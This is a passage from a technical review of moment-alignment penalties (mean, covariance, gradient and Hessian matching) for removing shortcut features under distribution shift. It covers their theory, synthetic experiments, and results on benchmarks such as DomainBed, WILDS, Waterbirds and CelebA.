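Within a range of penalty weights, the penalty removes the shortcut and keeps the stable feature, though at a reduced loading if the stable feature's moments also differ across environments. This range exists only if the shortcut is removed at a lower weight than the stable feature. The weight at which a feature is removed depends on its task signal relative to its sensitivity to the environment, so a shortcut that predicts the label very well in training can remain at weights that remove a weaker stable feature.

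Differences in class proportions narrow the window because they move the mean of a stable feature. In the earlier label-shift example with one feature, the environment means differ by 0.8, so $\gamma=1.28$. With a task signal of 1 and weight decay of 0.1, a mean penalty removes this feature at strength 7.7, even though the feature is perfectly stable.

Sampling error has a similar effect. In simulated data where a stable feature's true sensitivity was zero, Wang and colleagues measured an average of 0.029 with 256 examples per environment and 0.0005 with 8,192. A stable feature with a task signal of 0.5 and weight decay of 0.1 would survive a mean penalty strength of up to about 84 with 256 examples and 4,600 with 8,192. Strong mean penalties are therefore riskier with small batches.

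### Where existing methods fall

Wang and colleagues apply the same expansion around zero to other training methods to predict how each one affects a shortcut as its strength increases.

| Method | What it compares or changes | Leading term near zero | Predicted effect on a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean penalty (linear MMD) | Means | Second power | Removal at a finite strength |
| CORAL with means | Means and covariances | Second power | Removal at a finite strength |
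| MMD with a Gaussian kernel | Whole distributions | Second power if means differ | Removal, with a modified path |
| IGA | Gradients of the loss | Second power | Removal, with a modified path |
| Deep CORAL | Covariances | Fourth power | Gradual shrinkage |
| Fishr | Variances of the head's gradients | Fourth power | Gradual shrinkage |
| V-REx | Average losses | Fourth power if losses without the feature are equal | Gradual shrinkage |
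| IRM | Whether one head is optimal everywhere | Fourth power, then a negative sixth | Irregular path, with sharp drops |
| GroupDRO | Gives more weight to environments with high loss | Changed task signal | A remainder that may persist |
| DANN | How well a classifier can tell environments apart | Varies during training | Unstable paths |
| Fish, MLDG | Agreement between gradients | Either sign | Suppression at first, instability later |
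| ERM, Mixup | Nothing across environments | No fixed penalty | No controlled suppression |

The irregular path of IRM follows from its penalty, which is zero at any loading that is optimal in every environment, as well as at zero. Suppose $m=1$ and the shortcut's task signals are 0.6 and 0.4 in two environments. The average penalty is

$$\beta^4-\beta^3+0.26\,\beta^2,$$

which rises until the loading reaches about 0.27, falls until 0.48, and then rises again. A strong penalty can hold the shortcut near 0.48, above its unpenalized loading of 0.4, or push it to zero if training starts below the hump.

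GroupDRO leaves some loading on the shortcut for a different reason. If the task signals are 0.8 and 0.2, the environment with the weaker signal has the higher loss, so GroupDRO gives it all the weight. The shortcut still helps slightly in that environment, so the loading settles at (0.2 − 0.1)/1 = 0.1.

### Limits of the two-weight model

The loading formula is exact only for this objective. For other losses and networks, the theory predicts behaviour near the point where a feature appears or disappears, and higher powers can matter when the penalties are strong. The general theorem assumes smooth activation functions, so in a ReLU network it applies only within a region where no unit switches on or off. Wang and colleagues instead test the broader pattern on small ReLU networks.

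Depth also changes the onset. With two weights below the head instead of one, the prediction depends on a product of three weights. Near zero, this product is smaller than the weight decay term, so a feature with small weights always shrinks toward zero, and a learned feature jumps to zero as the penalty increases. The mean penalty is still quadratic in the scale of the representation, but the formula for $\lambda_c$ no longer applies.

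Another restriction is that each feature has its own gate. Suppose $x_1=s+b$ and $x_2=-b$, where $s$ is stable and the mean of $b$ differs between environments. Their sum, $s$, is stable, but a mean penalty on the separately gated features suppresses both. A network avoids this if it can add the two features before the aligned layer. Wang and colleagues also use a matrix of environmental sensitivities to construct a penalty that accounts for such cancellations. They note that a finite number of training environments cannot determine this matrix without further assumptions about the data.

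### Moments of features and derivatives of the loss

Fishr compares gradients, yet it appears in the table beside covariance alignment. *Moment Alignment* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2025) explains this through the derivatives of the loss with respect to a linear head. The gradient contains the first derivatives, and the Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves.

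A softmax head computes a score $w_k^\top z$ for each class $k$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_k$. Let $y_k$ be 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. For one example, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $w_k$ is

$$(p_k-y_k)\,z,$$

and the part of the Hessian that links classes $k$ and $c$ is

$$p_k(1-p_k)\,zz^\top\ \text{ if }k=c,\qquad -p_kp_c\,zz^\top\ \text{ if }k\ne c.$$

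The average gradient and Hessian over an environment are both weighted moments of the features. The gradient is a first moment weighted by prediction errors, and the Hessian is a second moment weighted by predicted probabilities.

Because of these weights, matching gradients is not equivalent to aligning pooled means. With two equally common classes and a head whose weights are all zero, every probability is one half and the average gradient for the positive class is $-\tfrac14(\mu_+-\mu_-)$, where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the class means. Adding a constant to every representation at one hospital changes its pooled mean but not this gradient.

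The match is closer for second moments. If the head also has an intercept, which amounts to an extra feature that always equals 1, the Hessian for the same untrained head is

$$\frac14\begin{pmatrix}C+\mu\mu^\top&\mu\\ \mu^\top&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is a quarter of the matrix that Gharib and colleagues use to combine both moments, so if the Hessians are equal at this point, the means and covariances are equal too.

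After training, the weight $p_k(1-p_k)$ is largest for inputs the head is uncertain about. The standard normal feature and the ±1 coin flip from an earlier example have the same mean and variance, so their Hessians agree for the untrained head. For a head with log-odds of $3z$, the second derivatives are 0.028 for the normal feature and 0.045 for the coin flip. Matching pooled covariances therefore does not guarantee that the Hessians match for the trained head.

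*Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion. It shows that matching gradients aligns errors and error-weighted features, while matching Hessians aligns features and covariances weighted by the head's outputs. It treats CORAL, by which it means the variant that matches both means and covariances, as a partial version of this alignment.

The correspondence is simplest for squared error, whose Hessian is exactly the average of $zz^\top$ for any head and whose higher derivatives are all zero. This is consistent with the earlier result for linear models, which also required only two moments.

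### The bound on target error

Chen and colleagues use these derivatives to bound the loss in a new environment. A head's excess loss is its loss minus the lowest loss that any head under consideration achieves in the same environment. Let $T_{ij}$ be the largest amount by which a head's excess loss in environment $j$ can exceed its excess loss in environment $i$, among heads that are close to optimal in training. The bound is

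$$L_t(h)\le L_s(h)+L_t^*-L_s^*+\tfrac12\max_{i\ne j}T_{ij}.$$

Here $L_t(h)$ is the target loss of head $h$, and the stars mark the lowest achievable losses. The source loss $L_s$ is the loss on a hypothetical distribution at the centre of the training environments, not the average training loss. The factor of one half requires the distance from this centre to each training environment to be at most half the largest gap, which the proof assumes without justification.

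To bound $T_{ij}$, suppose first that one head $w^*$ is optimal in every training environment, as IRM requires. All gradients are zero there, so for a nearby head $w^*+v$ the excess loss in environment $i$ is approximately $\tfrac12v^\top H_iv$. Two environments can then differ only through their Hessians. Chen and colleagues obtain

$$\tfrac12\max_{i\ne j}T_{ij}\le\tfrac12\,\delta\max_{i\ne j}\lVert H_i-H_j\rVert_F+\text{smaller terms},\qquad \delta=\frac{2\varepsilon}{\nu}.$$

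The heads considered here have an excess loss of at most $\varepsilon$ in every training environment. The constant $\nu$ is a lower bound on the curvature of the losses, and it is positive if the loss includes weight decay.

If no head is optimal everywhere, the bound gains two terms. One reflects how far $w^*$ is from optimal in each environment, and the other is $\tfrac12\sqrt\delta\,\lVert\nabla_i-\nabla_j\rVert$, where $\nabla_i$ is the gradient in environment $i$. When $\delta$ is small, $\sqrt\delta$ is much larger than $\delta$, so a gradient mismatch matters more than a Hessian mismatch of the same size. Chen and colleagues therefore penalize both gradient and Hessian mismatches in a method they call closed-form moment alignment. For 1,024 features and three grades, the full Hessian has about 9.4 million entries, nine times as many as the covariance matrix.

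The Hessian bound gives a reason to match these derivatives, but it is often too loose to certify a model. When a shared optimum exists, every excess loss under consideration lies between 0 and $\varepsilon$ by definition, so two of them cannot differ by more than $\varepsilon$. The Hessian bound is tighter than this limit only if the Hessians differ by less than $\nu$. In the squared-error example with correlations of 0.8 and −0.8, the Hessians differ by 2.26 and $\nu$ is 0.2. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the Hessian bound is 0.11, eleven times the limit that follows from the definition.

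The strongest assumption is that the target is a mixture of the training environments, as if each target example came from one of the training hospitals. Chen and colleagues defend it by noting that mixtures of enough Gaussians can approximate any smooth distribution. But that approximation depends on choosing the Gaussians to fit the target, and a developer's training hospitals are fixed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail or be impossible to verify.

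If the target distribution is a mixture of the training distributions, any model's target loss is a weighted average of its training-environment losses and cannot exceed the worst of them. A developer could estimate that worst loss directly, without comparing moments or derivatives. But the mixture assumption excludes many of the shifts that motivate alignment. If a stain feature averages 10 at one training hospital and 13 at the other, no mixture of the two has an average of 16. If a shortcut agrees with the label for 90% of examples in one environment and 80% in another, its agreement rate in any mixture is between 80% and 90%, so the bound does not cover a hospital where the relationship reverses.

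## Constructed experiments: shifts placed in the mean or in the covariance

In a constructed experiment, the researcher decides which features are shortcuts and which of their moments change between environments. When a method fails, the researcher therefore knows what it failed to correct, which is rarely known with data from real hospitals. A success is weaker evidence, because the researcher may have given the shift the form that the method can detect.

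### Linear data with known shortcuts

Wang and colleagues (2022) tested ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov, their algorithms for finding stable features from class means and class covariances, on Linear Unit-Tests. This is a set of small artificial problems, published by Aubin and colleagues in 2021, each with five stable features and five shortcuts. Wang and colleagues trained on two to ten environments with 10,000 examples each and averaged the results over 50 random seeds. In the test environments, the shortcuts were shuffled among the examples so that they no longer predicted the label. They compared the algorithms with an "oracle", the best predictor that uses only the stable features.

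In a problem called Example 3, the stable features have class means of ±0.1. The shortcut means come from a standard normal distribution, separately for each environment, so they are about ten times as large. Every feature has the same variance in every environment, so only the means shift and ISR-Cov has no covariance shift to use. ISR-Mean matched the oracle once it had more than five environments, as its theorem predicts, while IRM and the other methods needed more environments.

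Wang and colleagues (2022) then changed only the variance of the shortcuts, drawing a new standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.3 in each environment. The standard deviation of the stable features stayed at 0.1. ISR-Cov now matched the oracle with two environments, while the other methods performed about as before. Because nothing else changed, this comparison isolates the value of second moments. The results were similar when a random rotation mixed stable features and shortcuts.

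Example 2 imitates photographs of cows and camels. The animal features are stable but 50 times smaller in scale than the background features, and the background matches the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of examples in the first three environments. Both algorithms matched the oracle with few environments, even though the background provides five shortcut features. They needed few because the five features shift together. Within a class, the mean of these features is 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98 in the three environments, always along the same direction, and their covariance changes only along that direction. Comparing two environments is therefore enough to identify the direction.

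These problems follow the theorems' assumptions closely. In the variant of Example 3, all shortcuts have the same variance, and 10,000 examples are plenty to estimate a covariance matrix with 55 distinct entries. The results confirm that the theory holds under sampling error of that size. The experiments do not test cases where only some of the shortcuts change their variance.

Chen and colleagues (2021) tested iterative feature matching on a harder linear problem, with three stable features, 32 shortcuts and only 1,000 examples per environment. Both the means and the full covariance matrices of the shortcuts vary at random, and the shortcut means change sign at test time. The stable features alone allow an accuracy of 95.8%. Iterative feature matching had the highest test accuracy for a given number of training environments, which ranged from three to 15. A version of CORAL that compares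 means and covariances within each class also needed far fewer environments than ERM and IRM.

The advantage over CORAL suggests that matching the features before training the head helps. Giving each layer its own group of environments worked almost as well as using all environments at every layer, although the theorem covers only separate groups. The mean and the covariance both shift in this experiment, and both matching methods compare them, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from matching each.

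### Digits with noise of changing covariance

For a test with equal means, Chen and colleagues modified MNIST, a collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They split the images into 12 groups and added a row of 28 noise pixels to each image. Each digit has a signature, an average for these pixels that is the same in all training environments. The covariance of the noise around the signature is a different random matrix in each environment. At test time, each image gets noise around the signature of a randomly chosen digit, so the noise no longer predicts the label.

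Each pixel carries little information about the digit, because the noise has a standard deviation of about 5.3 per pixel, compared with 1.6 for the differences among signatures. But the 28 pixels together are enough to distinguish two typical digits about 87% of the time, so the shortcut is useful during training.

The classifiers were ReLU networks, trained on the classification loss with or without a CORAL penalty on means and covariances within each class. Test accuracies for three networks were:

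| Training method | One hidden layer (24 units) | Three layers (128, 50, 24) | Three layers (24, 24, 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.6% | 56.0% | 62.1% |
| IRM | 59.0% | 56.1% | 62.3% |
| CORAL at the last layer | 69.1% | 65.2% | 67.2% |
| CORAL at every layer, separate environments | 69.1% | 75.5% | 70.6% |
| CORAL at every layer, all environments | 69.1% | 77.9% | 70.4% |

Matching at the last layer alone improves on ERM by 5 to 11 percentage points. Matching at every layer adds another 12.7 points in the network whose layers shrink from 128 to 24 units, but only about 3 in the network with constant widths, which leaves the latter barely ahead of the network with a single hidden layer. Chen and colleagues conclude that shrinking the features from layer to layer is crucial, as in their algorithm, where each round discards some shortcut dimensions.

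The comparison doesn't fully establish this because the shrinking network also has a first layer more than five times as wide, and the extra capacity could explain part of the gain. A three-layer network with 128 units throughout would help separate the two explanations.

The experiment also leaves uncertain how much of the gain comes from the covariance part of the penalty, because it did not include a mean penalty on the hidden layers. Such a penalty might have worked too, since ReLUs turn differences in covariance into differences in mean, even when the class means agree at the input, as they do here. Chen and colleagues also chose the penalty strengths and learning rates by test accuracy, so the table shows what each method can achieve with ideal tuning. A developer could not tune this way without labelled data from the new environment.

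### Mean-only, covariance-only and combined penalties

Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the penalties separately. Their synthetic data have a stable feature, a shortcut and four features of pure noise. With the label $y=\pm1$ and independent standard normal noise $\epsilon$, the two informative features are

$$x_{\text{stable}}=0.6\,y+\epsilon_1,\qquad x_{\text{shortcut}}=(0.8+0.3\,\zeta_e)\,y+\zeta_e+0.5\,\epsilon_2,$$

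where $\zeta_e$ takes the values −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 in the four training environments. The mean of the shortcut equals $\zeta_e$, and its variance rises from 0.41 in the first environment to 1.70 in the last. Both kinds of penalty therefore have a difference to act on. In the test environments, the 0.8 becomes −0.8, which reverses the shortcut's usual relation to the label.

In the linear model from the theory, where each feature has its own gate, the penalties behaved largely as predicted. The mean penalty and the combined penalty each removed the shortcut at a finite strength, while the covariance penalty shrank it gradually but did not remove it entirely. The same pattern appeared in ReLU networks with one, two and three hidden layers, although the changes occurred at different penalty strengths.

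Wang and colleagues (2026) also estimated the removal threshold from trained models without using the theory to choose the range. The estimates agreed with the formula for both the mean penalty and the combined penalty, so adding the covariance term did not move the threshold. However, only four of the 12 settings for each method had enough usable points for an estimate.

### Stable features lost to sampling error

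A strong mean penalty also suppressed the stable feature, and this happened much earlier with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192. The likely cause is the sampling error in the environment means, described above.

For these data, the threshold formula predicts that the shortcut disappears at a strength of about 0.6 with either 256 or 8,192 examples. It predicts that the stable feature disappears at a strength of about 56 with 256 examples and about 3,000 with 8,192.

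The combined penalty has the same side effect because it contains the same mean term. Penalties that used the true environmental sensitivities, which a developer does not know, instead of estimates preserved the stable feature at every strength tested. This supports sampling error as the explanation.

Another experiment shows that more data would not always help. It uses two features whose shifts across environments cancel when the features are added, as in the earlier example of separate gates. Penalizing each feature separately removed both the shortcut and the stable sum. Penalties that used the known relation between the shifts preserved the sum, but none of the ordinary methods did so consistently.

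### A bright marker on digit images

In an image experiment, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with 25% of the labels flipped. The shortcut was a bright marker in the upper-left corner. Across the training environments, it agreed with the label in 83% to 87% of examples, and its frequency varied from 43% to 57%. It agreed with the label in only 15% of test examples.

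They measured reliance on the marker as the average change in the model's score when the marker was added to test images, relative to the change without a penalty. They measured retention of the digits as the AUROC for the true digit group. Because of the flipped labels, even a model that recognizes every digit group perfectly can reach a test AUROC of only 0.75.

In one version, every environment contained the same digit images with the same flipped labels, so only the marker differed. The results at selected penalty strengths were:

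| Training method | Reliance on the marker | AUROC for the true digit group | Test AUROC with the marker reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1 | 0.977 | 0.215 |
| Mean penalty | 0.010 | 0.981 | 0.734 |
| Mean and covariance penalty | 0.010 | 0.980 | 0.731 |
| V-REx | 0.006 | 0.974 | 0.735 |
| Fishr | 0.008 | 0.978 | 0.735 |

The mean penalty nearly eliminated reliance on the marker without damaging digit recognition, and adding the covariance penalty made no measurable difference. The covariance penalty alone left considerable reliance on the marker over much of the range of strengths.

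This last result does not show that covariance penalties are generally weak, because the variance at the input differed too little to give the penalty much to act on. A marker present in 43% of images has a variance of 0.246, compared with 0.250 for one present in half of them. The fourth power also cannot be the whole explanation, since V-REx and Fishr, which compare losses and gradients, are fourth-power penalties in the theory too, and both reduced reliance on the marker to below 1%.

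In the other version, each environment had different images. Wang and colleagues (2026) matched them closely in groups of four and kept the digit counts identical, so the average images were almost the same. Removing the marker now tended to damage digit recognition as well. Results for the mean penalty and the combined penalty varied widely across random seeds, and some runs lost much of the digit information. V-REx, at one of its better settings, reached a test AUROC of only 0.545.

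The second version is closer to practice, since two hospitals do not treat the same patients. But it also has a quarter as many images per environment (10,840 instead of 43,370), so the experiment cannot separate the effect of using different images from the effect of having fewer.

The shortcut's mean shifts in all of these comparisons between mean-only and covariance-only penalties. Chen and colleagues used noisy digits whose class means are equal at the input, but they did not test a penalty on the means alone. So none of these experiments tests whether a mean penalty on a deep network's hidden layers can handle a pure covariance shift at the input. That would be the most direct test of whether deep networks need covariance alignment.

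### The order in which networks learn moments

Another way to learn which moments matter is to ask when a network starts to use each of them. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, began with a single artificial neuron and two classes of points. They expanded the equations of gradient descent in powers of the weights. At the lowest order, the weights point along the difference between the class means,

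$$w\propto m=\mu_+-\mu_-.$$

At the next order, they take the covariance within classes, $C_w$, into account:

$$w\propto C_w^{-1}m.$$

Later terms add corrections from fourth-order statistics. In simulations, the neuron passed through these stages in this order.

In the earlier example with correlated noise, the model becomes vulnerable to the covariance shift only when it learns to use the covariance. The early weights use only $z_1$ and reach 84.1% accuracy whatever the correlation. The later weights give the head $z_1-0.8z_2$, and accuracy falls from 95.2% to 72.1% when the correlation reverses.

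To test deep networks, Refinetti and colleagues built artificial copies of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For one copy, they sampled each class from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real photographs in that class. They made two others with image generators that also reproduced higher-order statistics. They trained the same network on each copy and tested it on real photographs. For about the first 50 training steps, a ResNet18 (a standard image network) trained on the Gaussian copy did as well as one trained on real photographs. With the other two copies, this lasted for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

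Fifty steps correspond to 6,400 images, or about an eighth of one pass through the data, and the full training run had 200 passes. Means and covariances therefore account for everything the network has learned for only a very short part of training. The order was the same in four other architectures, including a vision transformer, and in a ResNet18 pretrained on another image collection. All these tests used CIFAR-10.

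*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* reverses the design by training on real images and changing the test images. It motivates the order by expanding the loss $\ell$ around the average input $\mu$. To second order,

$$\mathbb E[\ell(x)]\approx \ell(\mu)+\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(HC),$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss at $\mu$ and $C$ is the covariance of the inputs. Higher moments enter through later terms, which should usually matter less at the start of training.

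One test edits the images of one class so that each pixel has the same distribution as in another class, while leaving the correlations between pixels largely intact. A person still recognizes the original object, but between about 16 and 4,096 training steps the networks classified the edited images as the other class, with the strongest effect near step 512. Another edit, which uses the smallest-change map for Gaussians, also matches the other class's covariances. Early in training, networks largely classified these images by the transferred statistics too.

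The same paper extends the idea to text. If each token (a word or word fragment) is represented by a vector with a single 1, the moments of a sequence are the frequencies of its tokens and their combinations. During training, language models from the Pythia family first improved on artificial text that matched real text only in the frequencies of single tokens or adjacent pairs, then became worse. They later improved again because they had learned to infer the statistics of a text from its earlier tokens.

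These experiments concern differences between classes at the input, whereas alignment usually acts on differences between environments in hidden layers. Refinetti and colleagues cite Fischer and colleagues, who found that processing in internal layers depends mainly on pairwise correlations, while input layers are also sensitive to higher-order statistics. If that holds generally, covariance alignment would cover more of the statistics the network uses in hidden layers than at the input.

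### Removing moments from the training data

If networks depend on low-order moments, removing those moments should slow learning. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* tested this on three image datasets. One edit gave all classes the same mean, and another gave them the same mean and covariance. The paper measured difficulty by the area under the learning curve, which is the validation loss summed over training sets of increasing size.

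Equalizing the means made learning harder in every network and on every collection. The effect was about the same across network widths and depths, so extra capacity did not compensate for the missing information.

Equalizing the covariances as well usually slowed simple feedforward networks more than equalizing the means alone. Two modern architectures, Swin and ConvNeXt, also learned more slowly at first, but their loss dropped sharply after about 16 passes through the data and ended lower than that of networks trained on the original images. This is because, as described earlier, using a separate matrix for each class adds new clues to the label.

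Two alternatives avoid adding such information. One applies the same projection to every image, which removes only part of the covariance differences. The other adjusts the images directly until the class moments nearly agree, while keeping pixel values within their normal limits. Convolutional networks learned more easily with either method than with the means alone equalized, apparently because the edits acted like data augmentation, which is training on altered copies of images. The paper concludes that current methods for removing second moments are unreliable.

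The risk may be smaller when the edits equalize environments instead of classes. The Swin and ConvNeXt networks gained from detecting the edit because it revealed the label. An edit with one matrix per environment reveals only the environment, which helps a classifier only if the class proportions or the relation between features and label vary across environments.

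## Image benchmarks and tests for shortcut learning

In image benchmarks, nobody chooses which moments will shift. The difference between product photos and webcam pictures may affect means, covariances and higher moments at once. Accuracy on such data shows how well a method works, but it is weaker evidence about which moment's alignment helped.

### Matching moments of increasing order

Early work on deep alignment relied heavily on Office-31, which contains 4,110 pictures of 31 kinds of office object. The pictures come from Amazon product pages, a webcam and a digital SLR camera, which gives six pairs of source and target domains. The task is unsupervised domain adaptation, scored by accuracy on the target domain.

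In their paper on HoMM, which extends alignment to higher moments, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared several penalties on this collection. They started from ResNet-50, a standard pretrained image network, and applied each penalty to a 180-feature layer just before the head. They also tested three transfers between digit collections, using a smaller network, and five transfers in Office-Home, which has 65 kinds of object in four visual styles. The Office-Home comparison is less controlled because they took the results for the competing methods from another publication.

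| Penalty | What it matches | Digits | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.5% | 75.0% | 54.8% |
| Deep Domain Confusion | Means | 79.2% | 75.8% | 59.3% |
| DAN | Whole distributions (MMD with several kernels) | 81.5% | 78.5% | 65.5% |
| CMD | Several moments of each feature | 89.6% | 77.5% | – |
| Deep CORAL | Covariances | 94.2% | 78.0% | 65.4% |
| HoMM, order 3 | Third moments | 97.3% | 83.7% | 67.3% |
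| HoMM, order 4 | Fourth moments | 96.9% | 85.5% | 70.0% |

Covariance matching did better than mean matching on all three benchmarks. The margin ranged from 15 percentage points on digits to about 2 on Office-31. Most of the Office-31 margin came from the two transfers between Amazon and the webcam. On the transfer from the SLR camera to Amazon, the two methods tied at 56.4%.

CMD matches higher moments of each feature but not products of different features. On digits it beat mean matching by 10 points and trailed CORAL by 5, which suggests that both the spreads and the correlations mattered there. The comparison is not conclusive, because the methods also measure distance differently.

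Chen and colleagues (2019) also varied the order of the moment they aligned. On the transfer from Amazon images to webcam images, accuracy rose from 74.4% with first moments to 79.3% with second, 87.6% with third and 89.8% with fourth moments. It then fell to 86.6% with order 5, 85.3% with order 6 and 80.2% with order 10. They attribute the decline to estimation error, since each training batch had only 70 images per environment.

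The first two figures are identical to those for Deep Domain Confusion and Deep CORAL, so they probably come from those methods' own code. The jump of 8 points from second to third moments may therefore partly reflect other differences in implementation, not only the order of the moments. HoMM's own second-order loss would not isolate the covariance, because it uses uncentred moments.

The higher-order penalties also required the aligned layer to use the tanh activation function, because a ReLU sets many features to zero, which makes most products of three or four features zero. The penalty weight was 300 for third moments and 3,000 for fourth moments on the object pictures, and 10,000 and 10 million on the digits. Chen and colleagues chose these values by grid search, apparently based on accuracy on the target. A developer without target labels could not choose the weights this way, and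 a weight that is wrong by a factor of a thousand could cancel the advantage.

### Unseen environments and the rule for choosing a model

The standard task in DomainBed and WILDS is domain generalization, without any data from the test environment. In both, the name CORAL refers to the version that matches both means and covariances.

The results of every method depend on how the researcher chooses settings such as the learning rate and the penalty weight. Training-domain selection picks the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. Test-domain selection uses held-out labelled data from the test environment, which a developer would not have.

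Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested a ResNet-50 on five collections of photographs and drawings, and a small network on two collections of altered digits. When they selected models using held-out data from the training domains, average accuracy was 66.6% for ERM, 67.5% for CORAL and 63.3% for MMD with a Gaussian kernel. CORAL was one of the few methods with a higher average than ERM. MMD's low average was mainly due to DomainNet, where it reached 23.4% and ERM reached 40.9%.

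The original results in *WILDS* were also mixed. In that benchmark, training settings are chosen using environments that appear in neither the training nor the test data. For wildlife photographs from new cameras, CORAL raised the macro F1 score, an average that weights every species equally, from 31.0 to 32.8. For tumour detection at a new hospital, it lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 59.5%, though both accuracies varied by several points between training runs.

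Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the DomainBed comparison with a small vision transformer, a more recent type of image network. They compared closed-form moment alignment, their penalty on differences in the gradients and Hessians of the head, with ERM, CORAL and Fishr. Their five collections included ColoredMNIST, where the task is to tell low digits from high ones and colour is a shortcut. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in one environment, 80% in another and 10% in a third. The table gives the average accuracy over all five collections and the accuracy in that third environment.

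| Training method | Average, training-domain selection | Colour reversed, training-domain selection | Average, test-domain selection | Colour reversed, test-domain selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.1% | 10.1% | 69.2% | 25.0% |
| CORAL | 67.0% | 10.2% | 68.7% | 26.9% |
| Fishr | 68.6% | 10.6% | 71.2% | 38.5% |
| Closed-form moment alignment | 68.3% | 10.0% | 71.5% | 44.3% |

With training-domain selection, every method scored about 10% when the colours were reversed, as a classifier that uses only colour would. This is because models that use colour do better on held-out data from the training environments than models that ignore it, which are right at most 75% of the time because 25% of the labels are randomly flipped. The selection rule therefore rejects models that ignore colour, which are the ones alignment is supposed to produce.

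Closed-form moment alignment beat ERM by 2.3 points with test-domain selection but by only 0.2 with training-domain selection. ColoredMNIST accounts for about two thirds of the 2.3-point gain. Chen and colleagues argue that test-domain selection is more realistic because few people would deploy a model without checking it on some data from its new environment. That is reasonable for many applications, but a developer with labelled target data could also use them to retrain the head, which makes ERM without those labels too weak a comparison.

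Results also differ widely between environments, which the averages don't show. On TerraIncognita, a collection of photographs from four camera-trap locations, closed-form moment alignment outperformed ERM by an average of 1.9 points with test-domain selection. It gained 19.7 points at one location but lost 7.3 at another and smaller amounts at the other two.

CORAL did worst on the same collection, with 29.5% against 34.5% for ERM under training-domain selection. Different species live near different cameras, so aligning pooled moments may have removed useful features, as the theory of label shift predicts. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found CORAL slightly ahead of ERM on TerraIncognita with a ResNet-50, at 47.6% to 46.1%, and the species frequencies were no more balanced there. The two studies used different networks and different amounts of tuning,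 since Chen and colleagues tried five random settings per method instead of the recommended 20.

### Closer moments without higher accuracy

Bringing moments closer together hardly changed accuracy on VLCS, which combines photographs from four collections. Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the differences in first and second moments during training. They stayed large with ERM, shrank with Fishr and shrank most with closed-form moment alignment. With test-domain selection, accuracy was 76.9% for ERM, 77.5% for Fishr and 77.4% for closed-form alignment. CORAL, which penalizes these differences directly, had the lowest accuracy at 75.9%. If alignment helps because it brings moments together, the method that brought them closest should have been the most accurate.

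HGP, an earlier algorithm, also aligns gradients and Hessians, but approximates the Hessian part by multiplying each Hessian by its gradient. It averaged 67.9% with test-domain selection, 3.6 points below the closed-form version and also below ERM. Chen and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including the approximation, the random search over settings and HGP's use of its penalty from the start of training. CORAL and ERM differ by half a point, less than the gap between HGP and the closed-form version, even though those two match the same quantities. A benchmark gap that small therefore cannot establish that matching covariances helps or hurts.

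A penalty can also raise accuracy without matching anything useful. A network can lower both the mean and covariance penalties by shrinking its features, which changes the effective strength of weight decay and the speed of learning. Researchers could check for this by applying the same penalty to randomly formed groups of training examples, whose true moments are identical. Any gain that remained would have to come from regularization, not from aligning environments.

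### Removing shortcuts from trained features

Other benchmarks name the shortcut, which makes a result easier to interpret. Three are in common use:

- **Waterbirds** has 4,795 training images of birds placed on new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the shortcut is the background. Only 56 training images show a waterbird on land.
- **CelebA** has about 162,000 training photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell blond from dark hair, and the shortcut is gender. Only 1,387 images show blond men.
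- **MultiNLI** has about 206,000 training pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut is negation, because words such as "never" are common in contradictions.

Each combination of a class and a value of the shortcut forms a group. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. A model that relies on backgrounds can have high average accuracy on Waterbirds and still misclassify most waterbirds pictured on land.

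Wang and colleagues (2022) applied their algorithms ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov to these datasets. The algorithms find shortcuts from class means and class covariances, respectively. They treated each value of the shortcut as an environment, so all images with a water background, for example, formed one environment. They took the features from a trained network, found the shortcut directions, shrank the features along them and fitted a new linear head. The original networks, a ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, were trained with ERM, with extra weight on small groups (reweighting) or with GroupDRO.

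| Dataset | Training of the network | Original head | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| Waterbirds | Reweighting | 87.7% | 88.0% | 88.7% |
| Waterbirds | GroupDRO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| CelebA | ERM | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| CelebA | Reweighting | 84.4% | 90.1% | 88.8% |
| CelebA | GroupDRO | 88.2% | 91.0% | 90.4% |
| MultiNLI | ERM | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
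| MultiNLI | Reweighting | 64.7% | 67.9% | 66.3% |
| MultiNLI | GroupDRO | 78.4% | 79.0% | 78.9% |

For networks trained with ERM, both corrections helped, and ISR-Cov did better than ISR-Mean on every dataset. Its lead was 24 points on CelebA but less than 2 on MultiNLI, where its results varied by more than that between random seeds. The gain on CelebA came with a drop in average accuracy from 95.1% to 90.1%. For networks trained with reweighting or GroupDRO, the two corrections were within 2 points of each other, and ISR-Mean was slightly ahead on CelebA and MultiNLI.

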